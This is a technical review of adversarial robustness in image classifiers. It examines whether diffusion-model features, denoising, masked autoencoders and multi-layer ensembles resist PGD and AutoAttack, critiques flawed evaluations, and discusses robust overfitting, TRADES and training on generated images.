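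$$\mathrm{SNR} \approx \frac{C}{K-1}\left(\frac{1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}\,h(w^+)}{1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}\,h(w^-)}\right)^2, \qquad h(w) = (1-\delta^2)\,w+\delta^2$$

where $C$ falls as noise increases but has little effect on the shape of the curve. With no noise, the fraction in brackets is 1. With moderate noise, $w^+$ is still close to 1 and the fraction grows. For $\delta = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 0.5$ it would reach 5.8 if the denoiser were certain of the class. With heavy noise the denoiser can no longer tell the classes apart, $w^+$ and $w^-$ both approach $1/K$, and the fraction falls back towards 1. Quality peaks in between.

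The prediction holds up well on real photographs, though they are far messier than this. Using released diffusion models, Li, Zhang and colleagues measured the SNR and the accuracy of linear probes on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Both rose to a single peak and then fell. The peak faded when they trained models on so few CIFAR-10 images that the models memorised them, so it seems to depend on the model learning something general about the images. Huang and colleagues use this account to explain why a small amount of noise works best, and they chose their noise level by the clean accuracy of linear probes.

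None of this concerns attacks directly, but the simplified world suggests what might happen under one. The directions that carry detail in an image of a dog carry class signal in an image of a cat. If an attacker adds a little cat signal to the dog image, the denoiser treats it as detail and shrinks it, but if the attacker adds enough to change the class weights, the denoiser treats it as class signal and preserves it. So there should be some protection against small changes and much less against larger ones, though we can't tell from the theory where a budget of 8/255 falls. The best noise level for clean accuracy also may not be the best one for robustness.

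### Can added noise drown out an attack?

A simpler version of the denoising argument does not rely on the features. You and colleagues also proposed a defence that adds noise to the incoming image and then removes it with their trained encoder and decoder. They argue that Gaussian noise much larger than the attacker's change should mask it, so that denoising removes both. Their noise had a standard deviation of 70 or 140 colour levels, while the attacker's limit was four.

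A short calculation shows what is wrong with comparing magnitudes pixel by pixel. Diffusion models usually work with pixel values scaled to run from −1 to 1, so a budget of 8/255 becomes 16/255, or about 0.063 per value. A CIFAR-10 image has $32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$ values. Take a linear score that adds up all the values with weights of plus or minus 1. The attacker raises every value whose weight is positive and lowers every value whose weight is negative, so all the changes add up:

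$$3{,}072 \times 0.063 \approx 193$$

Now add Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, the level Huang and colleagues use for CIFAR-10. On any single value the noise is typically larger than the attacker's change. But the noise on different values is independent and mostly cancels in the sum, which leaves a spread of

$$0.1 \times \sqrt{3{,}072} \approx 5.5$$

The attack moves the score by about 35 times the spread that the noise causes in it. To match the attack, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 3.5, on images whose whole range is only 2. Larger images favour the attacker, because the attack's effect on the score grows with the number of pixels, while the noise's effect grows only with the square root of that number. On a 224-by-224 colour image, the noise of 70 levels is 17.5 times larger than the attack at each pixel, but its effect on a score of this kind is about 22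 times smaller.

Equal weights are the best case for the attacker. If the score depended on only one pixel value, noise of 0.1 would hide a change of 0.063. But with weights drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution, the attack is still about 80% as effective as with equal weights, so the conclusion doesn't depend on an unusual choice of weights. Real networks aren't linear, but they respond approximately linearly to small changes, and PGD follows that approximation at each step. Noise that an experimenter fixes in advance hides nothing, because it is a known constant added to the image.

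Training on noisy images is different because it changes the weights. Suppose that the linear score is on the right side of the decision by a margin $m$, and that training has made the weights small enough that noise of 0.1 spreads the score by only $m/2$. Noise then flips about 2% of decisions. An attacker still needs to change each value by only 0.0036, less than half of one colour level, to use up the margin. Tolerance of random noise therefore implies some tolerance of attacks, but for a score like this one, it guarantees tolerance only of attacks about 17 times smaller than the usual budget. Song and colleagues' ResNet, for example, coped with random noise but not with attacks of the same size.

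If features trained by denoising are robust at 8/255, it must be because the network has learned to respond weakly to the directions an attacker would choose. You et al. provide a partial test. They pre-trained one vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a grid of patches) to remove Gaussian noise and another to fill in missing patches, using almost identical recipes otherwise, and then fine-tuned both as ordinary ImageNet classifiers. At a budget of 4/255, the denoising version was more accurate under a one-step attack (31.66% vs. 28.29%), but accuracy fell to 0.31% and 0.25% under ten steps of PGD, and to zero for both under AutoAttack. Little or no robustness from denoising reached the final classifier, though fine-tuning changes all the weights and could have erased some that the frozen features had.

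Adding noise and denoising at test time as well raised the accuracy under AutoAttack to 33.70%. Flooding is a poor explanation for this increase, given the calculation. Either the denoising network removes part of the attack, or the attack was too weak. The defence draws fresh noise for every image and runs a second network before the classifier, so it needs the same careful testing as DiffPure.

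### The case against learning by reconstruction

Denoising is a form of reconstruction, and *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024) argues that reconstruction teaches a network the wrong features for perception. A reconstruction loss counts every pixel equally, so the network reduces it fastest by learning the patterns that account for most of the variation between images, such as large areas of sky or background. The patterns that distinguish classes may contribute very little to the loss.

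Their main experiment used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in pixel space along which a collection of images varies most. They trained a small ResNet on TinyImageNet images filtered to keep only the top directions, which explain 90% of the pixel variance, and it reached 45% test accuracy. The same network reached 55% when trained on only the bottom directions, which explain about 20% of the variance. This mismatch between how much variance the directions explain and how well they support classification was worse for datasets with complicated backgrounds, more classes or higher resolution, and it largely disappeared for images without backgrounds.

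They also trained pairs of autoencoders (networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it) on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, adding a classification loss to one autoencoder in each pair. For the same reconstruction error, classification accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%, so good reconstructions are weak evidence of good features.

One of their theorems applies directly to Gaussian denoising. If the encoder and decoder are both linear, adding Gaussian noise during training makes no difference to how well the features serve any supervised task. The reason is fairly simple. The best linear denoiser multiplies the component along a principal direction of variance $\lambda$ by

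$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\sigma^2}$$

Adding noise shrinks the low-variance directions most, but it doesn't reorder the directions. A network with room for only $K$ features therefore keeps the same top $K$ directions as it would without noise, and a linear classifier on top can undo the shrinking. Masking parts of the image can change which directions the network keeps, and Balestriero and LeCun found that it often helped.

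This is compatible with the theory of Li, Zhang and colleagues, in which noise clearly improves the features, because their denoiser is nonlinear. It first estimates the class and then decides which directions to shrink, so the same component can count as signal in one image and as detail in another. A linear denoiser must treat every image the same way. The theorem therefore allows diffusion models to learn useful features, but only through this kind of nonlinear processing. Direct evidence that they do comes from a small attention-based classifier that Yagoda and colleagues tested on frozen diffusion features. It labels 74.3% of clean ImageNet images correctly, which would be impossible if the features held little information about the class.

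The objection is also about usefulness, and more useful features can be less robust. A small perturbation can imitate or erase a pattern with very low variance. If reconstruction favours large, high-variance patterns, its features might be less accurate but harder to attack. Balestriero and LeCun did not run any attacks, so their results do not rule this out.

### Masked autoencoders and high frequencies

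The best evidence that reconstruction can harm robustness comes from masked autoencoders. A masked autoencoder (MAE) hides most of an image's patches and trains a transformer to predict the missing pixels. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Masked Autoencoders via Test-time Frequency-domain Prompting*, Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023) compared MAE pre-training with other ways of pre-training the same transformer. They fine-tuned every version on ImageNet without adversarial examples, then attacked the classifiers with PGD.

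| Pre-training | Clean accuracy | PGD at 0.5/255 | PGD at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 81.8% | 26.2% | 8.8% |
| BEiT (predicts patch codes) | 83.2% | 25.0% | 6.9% |
| PeCo (predicts patch codes) | 84.5% | 31.2% | 13.1% |
| MAE (predicts pixels) | 83.6% | 14.3% | 1.9% |

BEiT and PeCo also hide patches, but they predict a code from a fixed vocabulary for each patch, which leaves out much of the fine detail. This suggests that the problem comes more from predicting raw pixels than from hiding patches. However, none of these classifiers is robust in practice. AutoAttack at 1/255 reduced all four to 0.1% accuracy or less, so the differences appear only under weaker attacks.

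Huang, Dong and colleagues explain the gap in terms of frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, in which low frequencies represent broad areas and high frequencies represent edges, textures and pixel-level noise. When they filtered out the medium and high frequencies, the MAE classifier lost more accuracy than the others. Its loss gradient was also larger at those frequencies, where ordinary attacks on photographs tend to make much of their change. They argue that predicting pixels forces a network to use capacity on texture and noise, and that the classifier then depends on them.

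This seems to conflict with the previous objection. Balestriero and LeCun argue that reconstruction favours broad patterns at the expense of informative detail, while Huang, Dong and colleagues argue that it makes the network depend too much on detail. Both could be right about different stages, since an autoencoder learns the low-variance patterns if it trains long enough, and fine-tuning for classification may then rely heavily on them. So we shouldn't expect reconstruction by itself to have one predictable effect on robustness.

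Huang and colleagues cite the MAE result as a finding about adversarially trained models, but it came from ordinary fine-tuning. When You and colleagues did train an MAE adversarially, pre-training raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 to 34.56%, from 19.50% with random initial weights. Starting from their denoising network gave 34.84%, which is indistinguishable from the MAE on 5,000 test images. They did not include supervised pre-training in this comparison, so an MAE may still be a worse starting point than a supervised network. But the MAE's weakness after ordinary fine-tuning does not make its weights useless for adversarial training.

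### Measurements on frozen diffusion features

Huang and colleagues tested whether diffusion features depend on high frequencies, as MAE classifiers do. On CIFAR-10, they attacked an ordinary classifier, an adversarially trained classifier and a linear probe on frozen diffusion features with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, then computed the frequency content of the perturbations. The perturbations for the ordinary classifier had a lot of high-frequency content. Those for the diffusion probe had less, and their spectrum resembled that of the perturbations for the adversarially trained classifier.

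So predicting pixels does not by itself give diffusion models the same problem as MAEs. Huang and colleagues think diffusion models probably avoid it because they are trained on noisy images. This is plausible, since noise makes fine detail unreliable, but diffusion models differ from MAEs in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. Noisy inputs are probably not enough by themselves, since features from a classifier trained on equally noisy images made a worse training target than diffusion features did.

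The spectra are also limited evidence about robustness. Huang and colleagues rescaled each one to run from 0 to 1, so only their shapes are comparable, and two classifiers can have spectra of the same shape when one is far easier to fool than the other. Low-frequency changes can fool a classifier too. On ImageNet, the diffusion model works on a compressed version of the image, so every attack has to pass through the compressing network, which may itself affect the frequencies.

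A second set of measurements used alignment and uniformity, two properties that Wang and Isola proposed in 2020 for judging features. Write $h(x)$ for the features of an image, scaled to length 1 so that they lie on the surface of a sphere. Alignment is about how close together the features of two related images are. Huang and colleagues pair each clean image with an adversarial version of itself, so good alignment means that the average of

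$$\lVert h(x) - h(x+\delta) \rVert_2^2$$

is small, where $\delta$ is now the attacker's change. Uniformity is about how evenly the features of different images spread over the sphere. Wang and Isola's usual formula for it is

$$\log\, \mathbb{E}_{x,x'}\left[\exp\left(-2\,\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert_2^2\right)\right]$$

with $x$ and $x'$ drawn independently. It equals 0 if every image has the same features, and −4 if the features of any two images are at right angles, so lower values mean a more even spread. A network needs both properties. One that gives every image the same features has perfect alignment, and no attack can move its features, but it cannot classify anything.

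Diffusion features were better aligned than the ordinary classifier's and noticeably more uniform. Adversarial training improved alignment but made the features less uniform, perhaps because the network became more stable by discarding information. Huang and colleagues conclude that diffusion features are mildly robust and diverse, and that a classifier trained to imitate them might lose less information during adversarial training.

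The alignment result is more relevant to robustness, but it is only as reliable as the attack that produced the adversarial images. An attack that aims to change the predicted class won't necessarily move the features as far as possible, whereas the feature-matching attack of Tramèr and colleagues is designed to do that. The uniformity result is harder to interpret. A supervised ten-class classifier learns to gather images into ten groups, which makes its features less uniform. A diffusion model isn't trained to group images this way, and its features may be spread out partly because they record backgrounds, colours and poses. This diversity could help, but features unrelated to the class would score just as well on uniformity.

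Huang and colleagues also tested whether robust classifiers already resemble diffusion models. They used CKNNA to compare the features of CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench with those of a diffusion model. This score is high when the same images are close neighbours in both networks' features. More robust models tended to be more similar to the diffusion model, but the correlation was weak.

They point out that clean accuracy could explain the similarity. The more robust models on the leaderboard also tend to classify clean images better, and two networks may resemble each other simply because both represent images well. To check this, they measured each model's similarity to an ordinary, non-robust classifier. Shared training data is another possible explanation. Many of the most robust models had trained on large numbers of generated images, and the diffusion model in the comparison is the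 one that generates images for DM-AT. A classifier that learns from a diffusion model's images might well organise images similarly, whether or not this makes it robust.

The most direct test is to attack a classifier built on the features. With the noise fixed in advance, Huang and colleagues' linear probe withstood small perturbations better than an ordinary classifier, but it needed adversarial training to be competitive against larger ones.

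## Is a classifier on frozen generative features robust without adversarial training?

Yagoda and colleagues come close to claiming that a defender can download a diffusion model, train one small layer on its features and skip adversarial training. They report up to 56% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 after very little training, though they concede that the best adversarially trained networks are more accurate and more robust. The 56% figure is unreliable because other results in the same paper contradict it, and because a similar classifier lost most of its reported robustness when Huang and colleagues re-tested it with expectation over transformation (EOT).

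### The classifier and its settings

Yagoda and colleagues use unconditional diffusion models, which train on images without class labels. They use DDPM, an early and widely used design, for CIFAR-10 and the larger ADM for ImageNet. They extract features with the method from *Do text-free diffusion models learn discriminative visual representations?* by Mukhopadhyay, Gwilliam and colleagues, which found that the feature maps of such models contain information useful for distinguishing classes.

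Yagoda and colleagues add noise to an image, pool the activations of one U-Net block into a vector, and use a small classifier, called the head, to turn this vector into class scores. The head is either a single linear layer or a single self-attention layer, which can weigh parts of the features differently for each image. They train only the head, using clean labelled images and the standard cross-entropy loss. For CIFAR-10, training takes 20 passes through the training set. The noise is new each time the classifier runs, so the same image can get different predictions.

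On CIFAR-10, the linear head resisted most attacks best with features from blocks 7 and 8. The choice of block affected the attention head less, and the noise level mattered more than the block for both heads. Accuracy fell steadily with increasing noise under weak attacks, but under strong attacks it rose from a low level to a peak at about $t=150$ and then fell.

In DDPM's standard schedule of 1,000 timesteps, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.04 at $t=10$, 0.11 at $t=30$, 0.29 at $t=90$ and 0.46 at $t=150$, on pixel values from −1 to 1. So the best setting against strong attacks used much more noise than the best setting for clean images. One possible reason is that the denoiser is insensitive to fine detail at high noise levels, including the attacker's changes. But more noise also makes the attacker's gradients less reliable, which would produce the same result even if the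 features were no more robust.

### The reported results

On ImageNet, a linear head at block 24 and $t=90$ classified 61.9% of clean images correctly and 46.3% under ten steps of PGD (PGD-10). An attention head at the same block and $t=150$ was more accurate on clean images (74.3%) but less accurate under attack (39.0%).

On CIFAR-10, Yagoda and colleagues compared their heads with other classifiers on frozen features, using 20 steps of PGD (PGD-20):

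| Frozen features | Head | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, block 8, $t=30$ | Linear | 72% | 49% |
| Diffusion, block 8, $t=90$ | Linear | 64% | 35% |
| Diffusion, block 7, $t=10$ | Linear | 82% | 5% |
| Diffusion, block 8, $t=90$ | Attention | 73% | 39% |
| Diffusion, block 8, $t=30$ | Attention | 85% | 25% |
| Diffusion, block 8, $t=10$ | Attention | 88% | 2% |
| FlowGMM | Linear | 68% | 33% |
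| Adversarial pre-training, Rotation | Trained on clean images | 87% | 18% |
| Adversarial pre-training, Selfie | Trained on clean images | 79% | 6% |
| Adversarial pre-training, Jigsaw | Trained on clean images | 80% | 3% |

FlowGMM is a normalising flow that maps images to a mixture of Gaussian distributions. Because its network is invertible, the features retain the attacker's change, and the linear layer can only downweight it. FlowGMM adds no noise at test time, so random gradients don't affect its 33%, though PGD may have failed against it for other reasons. The best diffusion head beats FlowGMM on both measures in this table.

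The last three rows use a method from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness*, who adversarially trained encoders on tasks that need no labels. These tasks were predicting an image's rotation, choosing the patch that fills a gap, and ordering shuffled patches. Yagoda and colleagues chose the version with a frozen encoder and a head trained on clean images. This matches their own set-up but is a weak baseline, because Chen, Liu and colleagues found that most of the robustness came from adversarial training in a second stage, after these tasks. With that second stage, an ensemble of their models reached 86.04% clean and 54.64% robust accuracy.

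Yagoda and colleagues also tried object detection on PASCAL VOC, which contains photographs with a labelled box around each object. They fed feature maps from several U-Net blocks through small adaptation layers into an existing detector's heads, and trained everything except the diffusion model. They measured mean average precision (mAP), which is higher when a detector finds the objects with the right labels and boxes. At $t=60$, the detector with convolutional adaptation layers scored 59.24 on clean images, 36.46 under an attack on its labels and 43.59 under an attack on its boxes. At $t=120$, it scored lower on clean images, at 45.43, but lost less under attack, scoring 41.85 and 42.11 respectively.

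These detection results need checking before anyone relies on them. At $t=120$, the convolutional and attention versions have the same scores on all four measures, to two decimal places. Two different networks would rarely match this closely, so one row is probably a copying mistake. Adversarial training also had contradictory effects. After it, one attention version scored 57.02 on clean images and 57.19 under the attack on labels, so the attack did not lower its score. A convolutional version got worse on every measure, including all three attacks. The paper gives no scores for an ordinary detector under these attacks, so it is hard to say how much the diffusion features contributed.

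### What is wrong with the attack table

The paper's fullest test applies eight attacks to six diffusion heads and to an ordinary vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. These are the most informative columns, in per cent:

| Classifier | Clean | PGD-10 | PGD-20 | BIM | APGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 97.88 | 52.04 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Linear, block 8, $t=30$ | 77.00 | 77.35 | 49.19 | 53.16 | 40.93 | 5.00 |
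| Linear, block 8, $t=10$ | 81.00 | 81.27 | 60.64 | 63.14 | 59.55 | 4.00 |
| Linear, block 7, $t=10$ | 82.00 | 81.59 | 5.59 | 8.99 | 6.92 | 5.00 |
| Attention, block 8, $t=50$ | 81.00 | 80.96 | 34.05 | 31.18 | 33.40 | 46.00 |
| Attention, block 8, $t=90$ | 73.00 | 73.79 | 39.43 | 36.94 | 44.38 | 56.00 |
| Attention, block 7, $t=90$ | 71.00 | 71.06 | 34.81 | 33.79 | 41.09 | 53.00 |

BIM is an iterative attack much like PGD, and APGD is PGD with an automatic step size.

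PGD-10 barely affected the diffusion heads, and four of the six scored slightly higher under attack than on clean images. Worst-case accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy for a deterministic classifier on a fixed set of images, because the attacker can leave an image unchanged. Random noise does not seem to explain the result, because the vision transformer has none and still kept 52.04% accuracy under PGD-10, compared with 0.27% under PGD-20. Its accuracy was also lower under FGSM, a single-step attack, than under PGD-10, at 44.01%.

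The ten-step attack was therefore much too weak, perhaps because its steps or its budget were too small. The paper's formula for PGD multiplies the step size by the raw gradient instead of the gradient's sign. If the code does the same, a small gradient barely moves the image, which could explain the weakness. The only attack used in the ImageNet experiments is also called PGD-10. It did lower accuracy there, but 46.3% accuracy under this attack is weak evidence of robustness, because PGD-10 leaves an undefended CIFAR-10 network right on half of its images.

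The AutoAttack column has a different fault. If $S_1,\dots,S_4$ are the sets of images that survive each of AutoAttack's four attacks, out of $N$ images, then

$$\text{AutoAttack accuracy} = \frac{|S_1\cap S_2\cap S_3\cap S_4|}{N} \le \frac{|S_1|}{N}$$

Two of the four attacks in AutoAttack are versions of APGD. With the same images, budget and settings, accuracy under AutoAttack therefore cannot be higher than accuracy under an APGD attack that it includes. Yet all three attention heads score about 12 points higher under AutoAttack than under APGD. One of them scores 56% under AutoAttack, which is the paper's headline figure, and 44.38% under APGD.

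The two columns could come from different images. The paper doesn't give the number of test images, but all the heads' clean and AutoAttack scores are whole numbers, while their other scores have two decimals. This would fit a sample of 100 images for the clean and AutoAttack columns. A score of 56% on 100 images has a standard error of about five points, so a 12-point gap could arise by chance, and all three heads could show it if they were tested on the same sample. But that sample would have to be unusually easy to classify under attack but of ordinary difficulty without one, since the clean scores are close to the PGD-10 scores, which are in effect clean scores too.

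Random noise is a more likely cause. An attack that computes a gradient for one draw of the noise finds a change that works for that draw, but the classifier then makes its prediction with a different one. AutoAttack can add to the problem because it skips images that the classifier already gets wrong. A deterministic classifier would get them wrong again, but a randomised one may have failed only because of an unlucky draw. If the experimenter later reruns the classifier on the images AutoAttack returned, some of these unattacked images will count as robust. AutoAttack's standard mode checks for randomness, and the software has a separate mode for randomised classifiers. Yagoda and colleagues do not mention that mode, EOT or any other way of handling the noise.

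The linear heads show the reverse pattern, with AutoAttack scores far below their APGD scores. The head that did best in the comparison with FlowGMM has 49% accuracy under PGD-20 but 5% under AutoAttack. Another linear head, at block 8 and $t=10$, has 60.64% accuracy under PGD-20, while the attention head at the same block and noise level has 2%. Overconfident scores could explain this gap, since they weaken attacks on the cross-entropy but not AutoAttack's other version of APGD. The CW attack, which also avoids the cross-entropy, reduced the same linear head's accuracy to 23.92%. Robust features are an unlikely explanation for the gap because both heads use the same block.

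The table therefore does not support the 56% figure, or even 46% for the attention head at $t=50$. The score to use is the lowest under any attack, which for these two heads would be the BIM figures, 36.94% and 31.18%, though the perturbation budget is unstated. Yagoda and colleagues suggest using AutoAttack to choose the noise level when robustness matters most. This is risky for a randomised classifier because it may just select the noise level that best hides the gradient.

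### Averaging out the noise

Huang and colleagues re-tested only one of the attention heads, the one at block 8 and $t=50$. Its robust accuracy was 17.3% under a simple attack based on EOT, down from the reported 46.0%. The heads at $t=90$ use more noise, so EOT needs more draws to get a reliable average, and their robustness could be higher or lower than 17.3%. But the evaluation of every attention head has the same weakness, and the defender now needs to show that the reported figures hold. Even 17.3% is an upper bound. It is much better than the vision transformer's 0%, but much worse than the 44.04% that Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network achieves under AutoAttack at 8/255.

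The fixed-noise probe of Huang and colleagues is better evidence about diffusion features than any of the randomised scores. It beat an ordinary classifier at small budgets but fell well behind an adversarially trained one at larger budgets. The probe is slightly unfair to the complete defence, because an attacker who knows the noise in advance can tailor the change to it, whereas against fresh noise the change has to work for most draws. Some of a randomised classifier's robustness can therefore be real. The probe also uses a linear head and a newer diffusion model, EDM, so comparing it with the re-test doesn't show how much the noise contributes.

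When would frozen features be enough? Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness (almost) without Touching the Pre-Trained Foundation Model?*, prove a condition for features in general. Let $c$ be the head and $h(x)$ the features, and suppose that the head's loss cannot change too steeply as the features change. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L\left(c(h(x+\delta)),\,y\right)\right] \le \mathbb{E}\left[L\left(c(h(x)),\,y\right)\right] + \kappa\,L_{\text{con}}$$

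The left side is the average loss under the worst allowed attack, and the first term on the right is the ordinary loss. $L_{\text{con}}$ is low if the features of an attacked image stay close to those of its clean version and far from those of other images. The constant $\kappa$ is larger when the head's output is more sensitive to changes in the features. A head trained on clean images would therefore be robust if attacks barely changed the features and the head was not very sensitive to those changes.

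Frozen diffusion features provide neither guarantee. The diffusion model is trained against random noise, so its training does not directly lower $L_{\text{con}}$ for changes that an attacker chooses. Ordinary training of the head does not limit $\kappa$ either. Liu and colleagues also construct an example in which an auto-encoder reconstructs attacked images almost perfectly but the classifier behind it still fails badly, because the classifier is very sensitive to the direction of the tiny remaining error. The classifier therefore needs to be tested even when denoising works well.

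### How much of the low-cost claim survives?

Skipping adversarial training saves computation. Liu and colleagues cite a case in which a small ResNet trains on CIFAR-10 in one hour on a single graphics processor, while adversarial training takes more than 20 hours. Training a head on frozen diffusion features requires neither generating attacks nor computing gradients through the U-Net. Twenty epochs over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images require one million forward passes. A typical adversarial training run of 200 epochs with ten PGD steps requires about 110 million forward and backward passes, though usually through a different and often smaller network.

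The defence is much less robust than the original scores indicated. The re-tested head has 81% clean accuracy and at most 17.3% robust accuracy, while the robust models in Bunzel's collection average 87.49% and 53.44%. The head is worse on both measures, so it doesn't even gain clean accuracy in exchange for its lower robustness. It also has to run much of a diffusion U-Net for every image it classifies.

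A defender who needs a robust CIFAR-10 or ImageNet classifier can download one of the dozens of adversarially trained models on RobustBench instead of training one. A head trained on frozen diffusion features makes most sense for a new task with few labels, a suitable diffusion model and no robust classifier to start from. Even there, the evidence supports only some extra resistance to small perturbations. Nobody has yet shown that these heads keep useful robustness on such a task under a careful attack.

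Liu and colleagues propose a compromise that also leaves the large model frozen. They put a small auto-encoder in front of it, train the auto-encoder adversarially to keep $L_{\text{con}}$ low, and then train the last layer on clean images. This takes less compute than adversarially training the whole system, but it still requires adversarial training for the auto-encoder.

### Robustness from the layers of an ordinary classifier

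The intermediate layers of ordinary classifiers, like those of generative models, have seemed robust. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) builds a defence from them. It makes several copies of the image at different resolutions, adds noise to each and feeds them all to the network together. A separate linear layer predicts the class from each of several intermediate layers. A rule called CrossMax then combines the predictions. It rescales the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate, then takes a high-ranking score for each class across the layers (the third highest in the released code) instead of the average.

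The defence relies on the idea that an attack that fools the last layer may not fool the earlier ones. It had over 90% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a claimed robust accuracy of 72% there and 48% on CIFAR-100, all without adversarial training. Its gradients also looked meaningful to people. An attack with no limit on perturbation size, starting from a blank image and targeting "cat", produced an image with cat-like features. Many robust networks have this property, so this seemed to be evidence that the gradients were informative.

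Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, re-trained the defence with its official code and attacked it at 8/255. They first tested the original attack on a version of the defended network modified so that every test image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The attack found one in only 60% of these tests, so its failures were weak evidence that the defence was robust.

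Plots of the loss around an image showed why. The surface was full of spikes, and most of them vanished when Zhang and colleagues held the random choices fixed, much as Huang and colleagues fixed the noise for their probe. CrossMax was the other obstacle. They got round it by computing the attack on a version of the network that simply averages the layers' predictions, and then using the resulting images against the real defence. Adding one technique after another gave these robust accuracies on 100 test images:

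| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + attack computed without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more steps, more random draws and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

AutoAttack overstated the robustness on CIFAR-10 by about 50 points. EOT was only one part of the successful attack, and accuracy more than halved again after Zhang and colleagues added it. Further work could therefore lower the 17.3% for the diffusion head, which came from a simple EOT attack. Zhang and colleagues also attacked images that the classifier had at first got wrong, since it might get them right with new random choices.

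The first version of the re-evaluation, which reported near-zero accuracy, had a serious error of its own. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) explains that the attack ran in up to 20 rounds and measured each round's budget from the previous round's output instead of the original image. The changes could total as much as 160/255, enough to obscure the image with noise. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged and corrected the mistake. The figures above come from the corrected attack, which saves its images for a separate program to check.

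Fort also attacked a stronger version of the defence that uses all 54 layers of its network, and reports a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues tested only models they could train with the released code, so the two results are compatible. Fort also argues that some successful attacks within 8/255 change what people see. At a lecture, he showed two attacked images with a short list of possible classes, and most of the audience chose the same wrong answers as the model, such as "road" for a house. Two images and a restricted choice of answers are too little evidence that this happens often, but a few ambiguous cases would not be surprising because CIFAR images are small and blurry.

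## Do diffusion features improve adversarial training?

Frozen diffusion features may be a useful addition to adversarial training, but they can't replace it. Huang and colleagues test this addition with diffusion representation alignment (DRA), in which a classifier trains on adversarial examples and also learns to imitate a diffusion model's features. Robust accuracy rose by about 0.5 to 2.5 points in every setting they report. How much this gain matters depends on how well adversarial training works without DRA, and the best current methods already get most of their training images from a diffusion model.

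### Robust overfitting

An ordinary classifier can usually train for a very long time without getting worse on new images, but Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that this isn't true of adversarial training. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, test accuracy under ten steps of PGD peaked at 56.8% soon after epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training set) and fell to 48.6% by the end, even though the loss on attacked training images kept going down. They call this robust overfitting. It appeared on all four datasets they tried and was worst on ImageNet, where accuracy against perturbations of up to 4/255 fell from 37% to about 15%.

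The peak came just after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates. Gentler schedules smoothed the curve but didn't prevent the decline, and their best results were worse. Changing the size of the network didn't prevent the decline either.

The simplest and most effective remedy was early stopping, which means saving the classifier's weights throughout training and keeping those that perform best under attack. Penalties on large weights and several ways of altering the training images did no better. Adding unlabelled images sometimes produced a more robust network than early stopping did, but the results varied greatly from epoch to epoch. This suggests that standard datasets have too few images for adversarial training.

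### The TRADES loss

Huang and colleagues build on TRADES, a version of adversarial training that Zhang, Yu and colleagues introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). The paper divides a classifier's errors under attack into natural errors and boundary errors. A natural error is an image the classifier gets wrong even without an attack. A boundary error is an image it gets right until the attacker changes it, because the image lies too close to the decision boundary. Robust accuracy is therefore clean accuracy minus the boundary error. Mądry and colleagues' network, with 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy, has a boundary error of 43.10%.

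TRADES has a separate term for each kind of error:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \beta \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_\theta(x_i)\,\Vert\,p_\theta(x_i+\delta_i)\right)\right]$$

Here $p_\theta(x)$ is the network's list of class probabilities for an image $x$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists are identical and grows as they differ. The loss $L$ applies only to the clean image. The attacker now tries to make the prediction differ as much as possible from the prediction on the clean image, rather than to make it wrong.

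Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the correct one a probability of 90% on the clean image and 60% on the attacked image. Both predictions are right, and the loss on the clean image is 0.11. The divergence between the two predictions is 0.23, or 1.13 after multiplying by a weight of $\beta = 5$. Training therefore mostly pushes the two predictions together, which moves the decision boundary away from the image. A larger $\beta$ makes the network more robust but less accurate on clean images.

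TRADES reached 84.92% clean and 53.08% robust accuracy with the same architecture as Mądry and colleagues' network. Its boundary error was 11 points lower than that network's, and its natural error was two points higher. However, early stopping accounts for much of the improvement. When Rice and colleagues trained with TRADES, accuracy under PGD was 55.9% at the best checkpoint and 49.4% at the end of training. Plain adversarial training with early stopping reached 56.8%, about the same as the published figure for TRADES. They found similar results for nearly all the other new training methods of the time.

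### Training on generated images

If the problem is a shortage of images, a generative model can supply more. RobustBench lists results for WRN-70-16, a Wide ResNet with depth 70 and width factor 16. The best 2020 version had 57.14% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when trained on the dataset's own images and 65.87% with additional real photographs. In 2021, Gowal and colleagues reached 66.10% with the same architecture, using 100 million generated images and no additional photographs.

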